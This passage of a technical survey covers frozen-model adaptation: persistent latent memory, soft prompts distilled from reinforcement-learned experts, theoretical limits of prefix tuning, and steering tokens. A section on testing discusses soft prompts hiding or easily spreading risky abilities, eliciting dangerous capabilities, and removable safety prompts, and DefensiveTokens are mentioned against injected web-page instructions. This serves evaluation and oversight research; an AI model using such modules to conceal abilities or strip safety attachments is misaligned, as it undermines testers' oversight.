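MemGen's weaver stays the same between training runs. Jeong (2026), in *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Decoder-Only LLMs*, describes a module whose contents change with every turn of a conversation and carry over to later sessions. Training covers an adapter of 0.8 to 4.7 million parameters for a frozen GPT-2. After that the adapter is frozen too, but it keeps updating a bank of 64 vectors. In most of the six designs tested, the update is

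new bank = 0.95 × old bank + information from the current turn

Four designs turn the memory into extra keys and values at every layer, and the other two read it through added attention layers. Jeong removed the memory and measured how much less the model's answers overlapped with the correct ones. Three designs kept a benefit of 7 to 9 points even for questions about the oldest material. The other three gave almost no benefit until the memory bank was ten times larger.

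It's doubtful how much of this is recall. If a memory keeps 0.95 of its weight each turn, something written 256 turns ago retains about two millionths of its original weight, yet one design with this update rule gained 9 points on evidence at least that old. Unless the model keeps rewriting old facts into the bank, the memory may be helping more generally, such as by fitting answers to the benchmark's style. The study also used only one benchmark and one training run.

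*MEMORILLA* (Fallahpour, Idehpour and colleagues, 2026) stores experience separately from the skill of using it. After every turn, a frozen encoder adds one vector to a store. A trained module reads the whole store and writes eight latents in front of the prompt. In text adventure games, training only this module with GRPO raised a frozen agent's average success rate from 18.6 to 24.2 percent. The agent had its history as text in both cases, and an untrained module lowered the rate to 15.3 percent, so the gain came from the module's training. An operator can delete a user's vectors from the store without retraining anything.

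### Which agent did the tester test?

In Yu and colleagues' second experiment, one agent could program and another mostly couldn't, although both had the same base weights. An operator therefore has to record each module's version, its training data and the order of its training stages. Training on the same three domains in different orders gave MemGen final averages from 57.67 to 69.73 percent. Each new version needs testing on old tasks as well as the new one. Each prompt also needs more than one run, because MemGen's trigger draws at random and can give the same prompt a memory in one run and none in the next.

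Rolling back is easy if the operator has kept the earlier module. For a memory like Jeong's, the record must include the bank, because a test with an empty bank doesn't cover an agent that has been through months of conversations. Each saved copy of the bank takes only about 100 KB for GPT-2. Removing a single fact is harder, because each update blends new information into the same vectors. Restoring an earlier copy also erases everything learned since. Jeong recommends that users be able to inspect, edit and delete stored memories, but the study provides no tool for this. *Implicit Graph, Explicit Retrieval* (2026) describes latent memory, including MemGen's, as still largely opaque. For now, overseers have to judge a new version mainly by how the agent behaves with it.

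## Reinforcement-learned skills distilled into removable soft prompts

MemGen's weaver can learn from rewards directly. In Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation (CSPD), a developer instead trains a full copy of the model by reinforcement learning, then transfers what the copy learned into a block of 256 soft tokens, called a soft prompt, for the frozen original. Zhang and colleagues, a different group from MemGen's, published the method in November 2026 and tested whether several separately trained prompts would work together in one model.

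Reinforcement learning usually covers one domain at a time, because mathematics, programming and tool use need different data and ways of checking answers. The developer ends up with several experts, each a full copy of the model, and has to combine them. One method is weight merging, which adds together the changes that training made to each copy's weights. Another is multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), in which a student model writes its own answers and training moves its token probabilities towards those of the expert in that domain. MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek-V4 both combine experts by on-policy distillation, DeepSeek-V4 with more than ten teachers, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026).

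In *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), training five experts took about 15,800 GPU hours, and distilling them into a 4-billion-parameter model took another 1,452. A developer who adds an expert later has to repeat the distillation. With CSPD, the developer trains only one more soft prompt.

### From an expert to 256 vectors

The expert answers questions from its domain, and a verifier discards the wrong answers, for example by comparing the result with a known solution or by running the code. The developer places the soft prompt at the start of the system message, before the question, and trains it to make the frozen base model reproduce the remaining answers:

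loss = average over (x, y) of [ −(1/|y|) × sum over t of ln p(y_t | P, x, y before t) ]

Here P is the soft prompt, x is a question, y is the expert's answer, |y| is its length in tokens, and p is the base model's probability. If the base model gives the tokens of a three-token answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss is (0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11) / 3, or 0.34. Dividing by the length stops long answers from dominating the training.

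This loss uses only the tokens that the expert wrote, whereas Cartridges training used the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The compute-heavy search for good solutions finishes before this training starts. For the experiments on combining prompts, Zhang's group trained each prompt for 200 updates, with 64 answers per update.

The verifier mattered less than one might expect. On mathematics with GPT-OSS, a 20-billion-parameter model, training on only correct answers recovered 96.1 percent of the expert's gain. Training on answers of which 31 percent were wrong still recovered 90.5 percent.

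A soft prompt trained alone may later have to work after other prompts. The base model computes the second prompt's keys and values while attending to the first, so they change with whatever comes before. Concatenated Cartridges don't have this problem because their keys and values are fixed. To prepare soft prompts for these changes, Zhang and colleagues placed 128 to 256 tokens of unrelated text, taken from the domain's other questions, before the soft prompt in half of the training examples. The loss excludes this random prefix, which is used only in training.

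With four prompts combined, the random prefixes raised the average score from 64.50 to 66.60 percent. Changing the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates, raised it further to 67.72 percent. The paper's main comparison is between 64.50 and the final system's score, which includes the gain from the optimiser, so it overstates the benefit of the prefixes by about 50 percent.

### Twenty-three experts

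Zhang and colleagues first tested single prompts on 23 public pairs of a base model and its expert, with 7 to 35 billion parameters. Ten of the tests were in mathematics, seven in programming and six in agent tasks. They measured how much of the expert's gain each prompt recovered:

recovery = (base with prompt − base alone) / (expert − base alone)

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, for example, the base model Qwen3-32B solved 24.90 percent, its expert DeepSWE solved 44.05 percent, and the base model with a soft prompt solved 45.65 percent. The soft prompt therefore recovered 108 percent of the expert's gain over the base model, calculated as (45.65 − 24.90) / (44.05 − 24.90) = 20.75 / 19.15.

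Recovery was at least 90 percent in 22 of the 23 settings, and in 15 the base model with the soft prompt matched or beat the expert. The table shows a selection, with all figures in percent.

| Expert and task | Base alone | Expert | Base with prompt | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Swallow-20B, mathematics | 76.53 | 90.21 | 89.67 | 96 |
| Qwen3-Swallow-8B, mathematics | 63.68 | 83.01 | 82.28 | 96 |
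| Nemotron-Cascade-8B, programming | 55.73 | 69.39 | 69.56 | 101 |
| MiMo-7B, programming | 50.17 | 52.87 | 52.55 | 88 |
| DeepSWE, SWE-bench Verified | 24.90 | 44.05 | 45.65 | 108 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B, SWE-bench Verified | 23.60 | 34.60 | 33.75 | 92 |
| TMax-27B, command-line tasks | 43.45 | 46.07 | 48.69 | 200 |

Some of these percentages are misleadingly high. TMax-27B succeeded in only seven more runs than its base, out of 267, and the prompted base succeeded in seven more than TMax-27B, which gives a recovery of 200 percent. On SWE-bench Verified, the prompted Nemotron base received the expert's predictions of where the bugs were, while the unprompted base and the expert had to find them unaided, so that result doesn't show what the prompt can do by itself.

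Zhang's group also saved several versions of each prompt during training and reported the one that scored best on the test itself. In one run with GPT-OSS, recovery peaked at 92.6 percent and had fallen to 85.7 percent by the end, so reporting the best version can add several points to the result.

The central finding holds despite these problems. Excluding the Nemotron agent, the expert gained more than ten points over its base in seven settings, and the prompts recovered 96 to 108 percent of that gain. In the later experiment with four domains, Zhang and colleagues used the last version of each prompt instead of the best one. The four prompts, each tested on its own domain, still recovered 92.4 percent of the experts' average gain.

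Very short prompts worked too. On GPT-OSS mathematics, two vectors recovered 51 percent of the gain, eight recovered 74 percent, and 32 recovered 90 percent. Recovery was lower with 512 vectors than with 256. Two vectors are unlikely to contain much new mathematics, so the base model probably already had most of the necessary ability, and the prompt made it use that ability more reliably. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) reports a similar result for an image generator. Steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning, with the model's weights frozen, improved it more than reinforcement learning on the weights did. These results do not imply that a soft prompt can add every skill, and there are theoretical limits on what a fixed prefix can do.

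### Four prompts in one model

To test combining prompts, Zhang's group took the fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from *To Mix or To Merge* and four of its experts, and trained a separate prompt for each expert. They then concatenated the prompts, 1,024 soft tokens in total, and used the same combination for every question. The table compares this method with other ways of combining the experts, in percent correct. AIME24 tests competition mathematics, LiveCodeBench tests programming, GPQA tests science, and IFBench tests following precise instructions.

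| Method | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base alone | 55.94 | 58.61 | 44.38 | 42.71 | 50.41 |
| Each expert on its own domain | 81.77 | 66.92 | 50.44 | 67.33 | 66.61 |
| Weight merging | 81.25 | 65.42 | 57.07 | 66.12 | 67.47 |
| MOPD | 83.28 | 66.24 | 55.21 | 66.42 | 67.79 |
| LoRA adapters, merged | 81.41 | 64.00 | 56.66 | 62.67 | 66.19 |
| Each prompt on its own domain | 80.89 | 64.67 | 49.24 | 66.71 | 65.38 |
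| All four prompts together | 80.47 | 64.67 | 57.77 | 68.42 | 67.83 |

The four prompts and MOPD perform equally well, as a difference of 0.04 points is negligible. This is a strong result for modules that were not trained together, and far better than that of Cartridges, which lost accuracy when Shepard loaded four of them together. The difference may be due to what the modules contain, since a habit of careful reasoning can help in several subjects, while one patient's record is useless for a question about another patient.

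Combining the prompts raised the average score by 2.45 points over the single prompts, and 2.13 of those points came from GPQA, the science test. The maths prompt seems responsible for much of this, because removing it from the combination lowered the GPQA score by 6.54 points. Similarly, in *To Mix or To Merge*, the maths expert scored 58.46 percent on GPQA and the science expert only 53.79. Beating the individual experts on average is therefore less impressive than it sounds, since the science expert wasn't the best one available for its own test.

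Each benchmark also tests mainly one of the skills, so the experiment shows that one combination of prompts can serve four kinds of task, but not that the model can use two of the new skills in a single task. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that when MOPD writes the skills into the weights, a model can improve on each skill without improving on tasks that need both. The student model improved on tests of programming and of long documents, but stayed at about the level of its base on programming tasks with long inputs. Across three such pairs of skills, it scored 18 to 24 percent below the best teacher on the combined tasks. Nobody has run the same test on combined soft prompts.

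### Adding and removing prompts

Zhang and colleagues also added the prompts one at a time, placing each new one in front of the others. They added instruction following, science, code and mathematics in that order, and the average score rose from 50.41 to 60.99, 61.67, 63.67 and 67.83 percent. Individual skills didn't always improve. Adding the code prompt lowered the IFBench score from 66.71 to 64.58, and adding mathematics then raised it to 68.42.

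Removing one prompt from the full set showed more of these interactions. Without the mathematics prompt, the average dropped by 4.16 points, but LiveCodeBench rose by 1.87. Without the instruction-following prompt, IFBench dropped by 12.88 points to about 55.5, which is still 12.8 points above the base alone. The other three prompts evidently supplied about half of the gain in instruction following, although no one had trained them for it. Removing a prompt therefore does not necessarily remove all of the skill it was trained to provide, and an operator who wants the base's original behaviour back has to remove every prompt.

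Zhang's group found that training each new prompt with the earlier ones in place gave lower averages at every stage than training it without them, ending at 65.17 instead of 67.83. The IFBench score fell the most, to 50.88 percent after the third prompt. Each new prompt's training data came only from its own domain, so the loss did not penalize it for weakening the earlier prompts. Joint training did help Hardalov's Cartridges, but there the training examples covered all the documents.

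The instruction-following expert also shows why keeping the base model frozen can help. Reinforcement learning on the weights lowered the LiveCodeBench score from the base model's 58.61 percent to 52.69 percent. Merging in the science expert's weights left the score at 52.54 percent. The base model scored 60.55 percent with the soft prompts corresponding to the two experts.

All these results come from one base model and four domains, with a single random seed. Zhang and colleagues also chose the optimiser and its learning rate using IFBench, one of the four tests, although they gave weight merging a similar advantage.

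### Tasks outside the four domains

A soft prompt can disturb behaviour unrelated to its training, as Cartridges did. Zhang's group checked for this on six other benchmarks. The base model averaged 50.3 percent alone and 56.6 with all four prompts, compared with 54.1 for weight merging and 53.5 for MOPD. The prompts raised tool calling from 47.6 to 55.6 percent. They also raised the score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, from 80.4 to 88.2. The only decline with the prompts was on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 64.6 to 64.2, while MOPD lost 3.6 points there.

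These results favour the frozen base, but MOPD also improved on the base overall, so training the weights did not cause general forgetting in this experiment. Wang and colleagues found more damage with a stricter test. Their distilled models reached 96 to 103 percent of the teachers' scores on mathematics like that in the training data, but on harder mathematics they scored 2 to 16 percent below the base they started from. The six benchmarks used for the soft prompts mostly cover different subjects rather than harder versions of the same one, so it isn't clear whether soft prompts avoid this problem.

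### The cost of serving many prompts

Zhang's group measured how much serving a different soft prompt with each request slows generation, using GPT-OSS on one B200 processor that handled 32 requests at a time. The model produced 721 tokens per second with no soft prompt or adapter, 715 with a separate soft prompt for each request, and 299 with a separate LoRA adapter for each. LoRA is slower here because the server does extra computation in every layer for every new token, while a soft prompt only makes the context longer.

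The inputs in this test were 20,480 tokens long, so 256 soft tokens added just over one percent. Four 256-token prompts in front of a 200-token question would make the input about six times as long. An operator who uses the same skill for all requests could avoid the extra computation altogether by merging a LoRA adapter into the weights, but the experiment didn't include that case.

### What the maths prompt changes

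Zhang and colleagues also tested how closely the base model matches the expert when given one soft prompt, the 256 vectors for GPT-OSS mathematics. They collected answers to 100 new questions, ran the models on the same text, and compared their probabilities for each next token. On answers written by the expert, the average KL divergence between the expert and the base was 0.225. Adding the soft prompt reduced it to 0.030, closing 86.8 percent of the gap.

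The changes in individual tokens suggest how the prompt works. It made the base model more likely to write "But", "Check" and question marks, and less likely to write "So" and "Thus". The prompted model more often stopped to question an intermediate result, as the expert does, instead of stating it and continuing.

The obvious written description of the soft prompt's effect does not reproduce that effect. Zhang's group replaced the soft prompt with an instruction to question and check each intermediate result, which closed 2.1 percent of the gap. A longer version closed 1.6 percent, a neutral request to read carefully closed 1.1 percent, and the model's high-effort setting closed none. The soft prompt's 256 vectors had closed about 2 percent before any training, so the instructions did no better than untrained vectors. The group tried only three texts, and a systematic search might find a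 more effective one.

Looking up the word with the most similar embedding is the simplest way to interpret a soft token, but it reveals nothing about what the prompt has learned. In soft prompts for six models, the nearest word was still the randomly chosen starting word for 84 to 100 percent of the vectors. This was true even though the vectors in five of the models had moved far from their starting words, with a median cosine similarity between 0.25 and 0.34, where 1 means the same direction. More ambitious methods try to translate soft tokens into text.

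Zhang and colleagues then restricted which tokens could attend to the soft prompt. 80 percent of its improvement remained when only the answer's tokens could attend to it, and 33 percent remained when only the input's tokens could. The second case is equivalent to processing a question with the soft prompt in place and then deleting the prompt's cache entries before the answer begins, so a third of the improvement would persist through the cached question.

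Different tokens in the answer also took different information from the prompt. At one layer, replacing what each token received from the prompt with the average over all the answer's tokens reduced the remaining improvement from 80 to 28 percent. A constant steering vector at that layer would therefore have missed much of what the prompt does. The experiment covers a single prompt, and how several prompts share attention is still unknown.

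### Testing the model with its attachments

Qwen3-32B solves 24.90 percent of SWE-bench Verified on its own and 45.65 percent with a soft prompt attached, with no change to its weights. The soft prompt is a small file. The one for GPT-OSS contains 737,280 numbers and takes up less than 3 MB. Testing a base model alone therefore doesn't set an upper limit on what it can do in use, and testers need that limit when they assess dangerous abilities.

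Soft prompts may not give people with access to the weights any abilities that fine-tuning couldn't. On GPT-OSS, a LoRA adapter of similar size recovered 95.7 percent of the expert's gain. But a small file that works on an unmodified public model is easy to share, and Zhang and colleagues warn that such modules could make risky behaviours easier to distribute. Training one requires the weights, and using it requires a way to insert vectors, which an ordinary chat service doesn't offer. The main concern is therefore modules that the developer or operator attaches to a closed model, or that anyone attaches to an open-weight one.

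Testers can use the same technique to look for hidden abilities. In *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, Nordby (2025) points out that a model may have a behaviour even if handwritten prompts fail to produce it. Nordby proposes training soft prompts of increasing length and recording the smallest number of soft tokens that reaches a chosen level of performance. A low number means the ability is easy to bring out. In very small models, four soft tokens were enough to make the model repeat a one-token string almost perfectly. Chess prediction kept improving up to hundreds of soft tokens, but the model still struggled to produce legal moves.

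By this measure, much of the GPT-OSS expert's mathematical gain took very little to elicit, since two vectors recovered half of it. A failed search is weaker evidence, because the fault could lie in the search rather than the model. Nordby found training unstable and often had to stop it early. A tester also needs examples of the behaviour to train on, and CSPD had them only because someone had already trained an expert.

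Evaluators already accept that they should try to bring out a model's full ability before measuring it, which they call elicitation. The British AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training computation would. Under the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), these techniques include fine-tuning, and testers should match the way the model will be used. Developers' practices varied when the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* compared eight of them in November 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI reported testing specially trained variants, such as versions without the usual refusals, and Google DeepMind reported using tools and repeated attempts. The comparison found no mention of elicitation methods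 for the other five.

An attachment can also make a model safer. In *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026), soft prompts trained to imitate separate guard models made small models safer than LoRA adapters did, with less than one percent more memory. The model loses this protection if the operator forgets to load the prompt or someone removes it, so it needs testing both with and without its attachments.

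Testing each module separately isn't enough either. The instruction-following prompt scored 66.71 percent by itself but 64.58 once the code prompt was added to the combination, which separate tests of the two prompts would not have predicted. A safety behaviour could weaken in the same way. Zhang and colleagues recommend considering modules alone and in combination before release, and note that XSTest covers only refusals. Four prompts can be attached in 64 selections and orders, and ten prompts in nearly ten million. Testing them all isn't feasible, so an operator would have to limit which combinations the server accepts and test those.

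## What a fixed prefix cannot make a frozen model do

Soft prompts recovered most of the gains from reinforcement learning in nearly all of Zhang's tests, but the base models could already do part of each task. To find out where a fixed prefix fails, Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind used coin-flip prediction, a task simple enough that they could calculate the best possible answer. They pretrained small networks on sequences of 100 flips. Each sequence came from a new coin whose probability of heads was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. They then froze the networks and searched for prefixes that would adapt them to other coins.

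### Three forecasts that no row of flips can match

A well-trained network of this kind behaves like a Bayesian predictor. It starts with every bias equally likely (a uniform prior) and updates with each flip, which gives a simple forecast:

probability of heads = (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

The simplest prefix is a row of invented flips, which the network counts as evidence. Such a prefix can adapt the network to a single coin with bias 0.2. Three invented tails give a forecast of 1/5, or 0.20, but one real head then raises it to 2/6, or 0.33. With 98 invented flips, 19 of them heads, the forecast is also 0.20, and a real head raises it only to 0.21. A longer row makes the forecast even steadier.

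A mixture of two coins is harder. Suppose someone picks at random between a coin with bias 0.2 and one with bias 0.8, then keeps flipping the chosen coin. Before the first flip, the right forecast for heads is 0.50. After one head, the second coin is four times as likely as the first, so the forecast is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After ten heads in a row, it is almost certainly the second coin, and the forecast is 0.80.

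| Predictor | Before any flip | After one head | After ten heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct for the two coins | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Uniform prior | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| With two invented heads and two tails | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| With three invented heads and three tails | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.78 |

With a uniform prior, the forecast is nearly right after one head but much too high after ten, because the prior still allows for coins with a bias above 0.8. Adding invented flips makes the predictor slower to react, which lowers both forecasts. Lowering the forecast after ten heads to exactly 0.80 would take 2.33 invented heads and as many tails, but the forecast after one head would then be 0.57. Raising the forecast after one head to 0.68 would take a negative number of invented flips. Using unequal numbers of invented heads and tails would make the first forecast, before any flips, wrong.

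The general reason is that a uniform prior leads to beliefs with a single peak after any sequence of flips, while the two-coin task needs two peaks. This depends on the pretraining, since a network pretrained only on coins with biases of 1/3 and 2/3 would keep both peaks after equal numbers of heads and tails. Genewein's group also show that an ideal predictor covering every computable pattern could approximate any computable target with the right prompt, although the prompt might have to be very long.

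### What soft tokens added

Soft tokens don't have to correspond to any flips, so the single-peak argument doesn't strictly apply to them. Genewein's group tested them on a Transformer with one attention layer and on an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence step by step. They compared six trained soft tokens, each made of 128 numbers, against all 64 possible sequences of six flips.

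For the single coin, the soft tokens made both networks' predictions optimal, while the best row of six flips did not. The predictions also stayed close to optimal for 200 flips, although the training sequences had only 50. Six soft tokens could evidently make the network's predictions as certain as a much longer row of flips would.

For the two coins, soft tokens again worked better than any other prefix but didn't reach the optimum. Using 25 soft tokens instead of six barely helped. Full fine-tuning reached the optimum, and so did LoRA on the Transformer. Training could have missed a soft prefix that works, so this is experimental evidence, not proof. But LoRA succeeded with the same number of training steps, so too little training seems unlikely to explain the soft tokens' failure.

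The most surprising result came from an untrained Transformer with random weights. Soft tokens brought it close to the optimum on the two-coin task and on coins of random bias, where good predictions depend on the proportion of heads so far. Its predictions got worse quickly after 50 flips. The same method had very little effect on an untrained LSTM, although the soft tokens may not have finished training.

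### Can a prefix change what a model attends to?

Petrov and colleagues looked for the limit inside the attention layer. A prefix can't change the proportions of attention among the other tokens in its own layer. It can only push the layer's output towards the prefix's own values. In principle, ten soft tokens can push in ten independent directions, but in the trained prefixes they examined, the split of attention among the soft tokens hardly changed with the input, so most of those directions went unused.

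Petrov's group tested this on small transformers that process lists of digits. A model with one layer and one head learned to sort lists in ascending order, which it did by attending to the smallest numbers first. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85 percent accuracy, whereas a prefix of one vector scored 0 percent. Another one-layer model had learned four tasks, sorting in either direction and adding one or two to each number, with nothing in the input to indicate which task to perform. A prefix selected the right task with 90 to 98 percent accuracy. The group think the model computes all four answers in parallel and the prefix determines which one it outputs.

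Prefixes could also combine skills. With a prefix, a 40-layer model pretrained on the same four tasks learned to sort a list and add one to each number with 93 percent accuracy. But it scored only 1 percent at replacing each number with how often it occurs in the list. This requires each position to find others with the same content, which none of the four tasks had taught. A four-layer model learned the counting task with 92 percent accuracy using LoRA but scored 0 percent using a prefix with the same number of trained parameters, so the prefix's failure was not simply due to its size.

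The strict limit applies to one layer with unchanged inputs. Petrov's group show that a prefix at the first layer can change attention at the second. Let o be the first layer's old output at a position, v the prefix's value and a the prefix's share of attention there. Write m(x, y) for the second layer's score when the query comes from x and the key from y. Leaving out the feed-forward parts and some other details, the new score between positions i and j is:

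(1 − a_i)(1 − a_j) × m(o_i, o_j) + a_i(1 − a_j) × m(v, o_j) + (1 − a_i)a_j × m(o_i, v) + a_i a_j × m(v, v)

The term with m(v, o_j) depends on the content at position j, so a prefix could, for example, make the second layer attend more to large numbers. But only m(o_i, o_j) compares the content at positions i and j, and the prefix can only scale that term. This limit fits the failure on the counting task.

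Wang and colleagues reply in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* that prefixes do change attention patterns in deep models. They compared final-layer attention maps of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with and without a prefix, and found clear differences in how the ordinary tokens attended to one another. They tested only two inputs, which is weak evidence, but the formula above already implies that such changes are possible. Their reply corrects a common oversimplification of Petrov's result more than the result itself. Petrov's group first wrote that prefixes cannot learn tasks that require new attention patterns. In a later version, quoted by Genewein's group, they wrote only that prefixes may not be able to.

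The two groups also disagree about why prefixes often perform badly. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* attributes the problem to competition for attention between the prefix and the input. It replaces the prefix with a small trained function of the query and adds the function's output to the attention layer's output, so the function doesn't compete with the input for attention. On a date-understanding task with one training example per class, the Llama 2 model scored 21.3 percent with an ordinary prefix, 67.4 percent with LoRA and 71.2 percent with the new function.

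This supports their diagnosis but doesn't rule out other explanations, because the new module can also express more than a prefix can. They report only one learning rate, 0.00002, which may be too low to train a prefix well. Zhang's soft prompts also worked well in much larger models, so the competition can be overcome. And the remedy loses a practical advantage of soft tokens, since the server has to run an extra operation inside each attention layer.

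### Universal in one theorem, helpless in another

Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) prove in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* that a frozen transformer can approximate any function in a large class if it has the right prefix. But they also prove that no prefix lets some frozen transformers learn two examples.

The universal result covers functions from sequences to sequences whose output changes at most L times as much as their input. For any L and any permitted error, a single transformer can approximate every such function, given the right prefix for each. The proof rounds inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves a finite number of functions. It then assigns each function its own prefix and constructs the transformer's weights to look up the matching outputs.

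Pretraining is unlikely to produce such weights, and the prefixes in these constructions can be impractically long. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* that a related construction would need a prefix longer than 10^(10^640) to memorise two short pairs of inputs and outputs. According to *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), such a network needs only one attention head for any continuous function, although its depth then grows with the length of the sequence.

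The impossibility result concerns a single layer and two inputs that end in the same token. The query at that last token is the same for both inputs, so the prefix adds the same value v to both, and only its share of attention can differ. The new output lies on the line segment between the old output and v. To reach the target for both inputs, the same v must therefore lie on each input's line from its old output through its target, at the target or beyond it.

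Suppose the old outputs are (0, 0) and (0, 1), and the targets are (1, 0) and (1, 2). For the first input, the prefix's value v must lie on the horizontal axis. For the second, it must lie on a line that starts at (1, 2) and rises, so no v works for both. A longer prefix doesn't help, because its entries still combine into one value for that query.

The theorem requires that the query, key and value matrices have full rank, that the feed-forward part can produce the required outputs, and that the two inputs are distinguishable after attention. The vectors must also have enough dimensions for the construction; four are enough if the feed-forward weights are small. In an experiment with ten-dimensional vectors, lengthening the prefix stopped reducing the error after a certain point, while fine-tuning the feed-forward part reduced it almost to zero.

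Wang and Chauhan's group extend the analysis to many layers only under a stronger condition, that every attention and feed-forward block shrinks the differences between its inputs. The transformer then never maps two different inputs to the same output, so it can't learn a task that requires this. Their bound on how much a block magnifies differences grows with the size of the prefix's vectors, so the guarantee covers only prefixes whose vectors stay below a certain size. When they trained a soft prompt for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the prompt's vectors kept growing until the loss stopped falling. This is consistent with larger vectors helping a prefix get around the limit, but it doesn't show that the theorem's condition holds in such a model.

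They also compare the number of trained parameters. For some sets of n examples, a one-layer model needs at least n soft tokens, or n × d parameters if each token is a vector of d numbers. For LoRA, a number of parameters proportional to n × d is enough. Both figures grow at the same rate, so they don't prove that LoRA needs fewer parameters, although the prefix may need many more than its minimum.

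Meyer and colleagues give limits for transformers with any number of layers. The number of input-output pairs that a prefix can reliably make a transformer memorise grows at most in proportion to the prefix's length. If the soft tokens' size is bounded, this number also has a ceiling, however long the prefix is. The ceiling depends on the model's weights, so the theorem alone isn't enough to work out how many facts fit into a particular model.

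Written prompts face tighter limits than trained soft tokens. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a written prompt is very long, the model will, with high probability, give the same answer to all queries that have the same length and last token. Finding the best written prompt is also NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

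### A prefix for random weights

The universal approximation results described so far rely on specially designed weights. But Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, prove that a single attention layer with random weights can approximate any function in a broad class of continuous functions, given the right soft tokens. The prefix depends on the function and the weights but not on the query.

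Each soft token stores one known point of the function and the answer there. Hsu and Lai solve linear equations to find vectors that make the attention layer calculate approximately

estimate = sum of e^(−distance² / 2h²) × answer / sum of e^(−distance² / 2h²)

The distance here is from the query to each stored point, and h sets how quickly a point's influence falls with distance. Suppose the prefix stores the answer 1 for the point 0 and the answer 5 for the point 2, with h = 1. The network outputs 3 for the point 1 and about 2.1 for the point 0.5.

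This method needs far more soft tokens when inputs can vary in many ways. With n soft tokens and inputs that vary in d independent ways, the error bound for fairly smooth functions shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−2/(2 + d)). Halving the bound takes about three times as many soft tokens when d is 1, and 64 times as many when d is 10. The proof allows the soft tokens' vectors to grow with n, so it doesn't conflict with Meyer's ceiling for vectors of bounded size.

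It also does not conflict with the one-layer impossibility result. Hsu and Lai's input is a single token, so different inputs always produce different queries. The two inputs in the impossible example end in the same token, so they produce the same query at that position and the prefix cannot distinguish them there.

### What the theorems leave open

These limits apply to prefixes that stay the same for every input. A coprocessor can write a different value for each of the two inputs that end in the same token, so the argument about the two lines does not apply to it. Petrov and colleagues note that their results may not cover soft tokens placed after the input, because those tokens attend to the input. Even if the soft tokens are fixed, their keys and values in deeper layers then depend partly on the input.

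A method to which the theorems don't apply can still fail, as Coda-Forno's frozen GPT-2 did on the ProsQA puzzles. The coprocessor has to compute something useful, and the base model has to be able to use it.

### Do soft tokens only elicit what the model already has?

Soft tokens can give a frozen model new information, since a Cartridge can supply the contents of a document. Researchers often say that soft tokens can elicit abilities but not add them, which is wrong as a claim about information. Petrov's group predicted that examples in the context would not enable a model to translate into a language it had never seen. The Kalamang experiment does not test this exactly, because the model may have seen some Kalamang and the measure counts partial matches, but the textbook's Cartridge did supply knowledge that the model could use.

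The summary works better for skills. Prefixes failed on descending order and counting but succeeded in combining sorting with addition, which suggests that a prefix depends on operations the model can already carry out. The gains in mathematics that Zhang's group got from only two vectors are consistent with this. But most of the direct evidence comes from tiny models. A large language model has learned so many operations that combinations of them may cover tasks that look new, and nobody has a list of those operations to check against.

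Soft tokens made even the untrained Transformer predict coin flips fairly well. It is more useful to say that the frozen model supplies the operations, while the prefix selects among them and can supply data for them to work on, than to say that the ability was already present in the random weights. If that counted as elicitation, so would anything a prefix achieves, and the claim that prefixes only elicit existing abilities could never be wrong.

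Testers who use soft tokens to look for hidden abilities should try fine-tuning before concluding, because they found no working prefix, that a dangerous ability is out of reach. Petrov and colleagues suggest that if training a prefix for a task fails, the model probably lacks a necessary skill, but the coin experiments show that this inference is risky. Pretraining had covered coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, yet no prefix that Genewein and colleagues found could make the network consider only those two biases. LoRA did so in 1,000 steps.

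## Steering tokens and DefensiveTokens: behaviours switched on per request

A fixed prefix works best when the model can already do what the developer wants, as is the case for many useful behaviours. Most chat models can answer in Spanish, keep to fifty words, or summarise a web page without following instructions in it, but they don't do so reliably. Steering tokens and DefensiveTokens are small sets of soft tokens for such behaviours, and an operator can choose whether to include them in each request.

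### One trained token per instruction

Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues introduced steering tokens in January 2026, in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*. They trained one input embedding for each of 15 behaviours that a program can check: answering in one of five languages, staying within a word range, using a particular capitalisation, or writing a set number of sentences.

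As with Cartridges, training is by distillation, with the same frozen model as teacher and student. The teacher receives a question with a written instruction such as "Answer in Spanish". The student receives the question followed by the steering token, and the loss is again the divergence between their probabilities:

loss = T² × KL( P(answer | question, instruction) ‖ P(answer | question, steering token) )

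T is the temperature, which is 10 here. Dividing the model's raw scores by T flattens the probabilities, so a split of 0.90 and 0.10 between two words becomes 0.55 and 0.45. The student then has to match the teacher on unlikely words as well as the most likely one. Each token was trained on 50,000 examples, with its instruction worded ten ways so that the token didn't depend on one phrasing.

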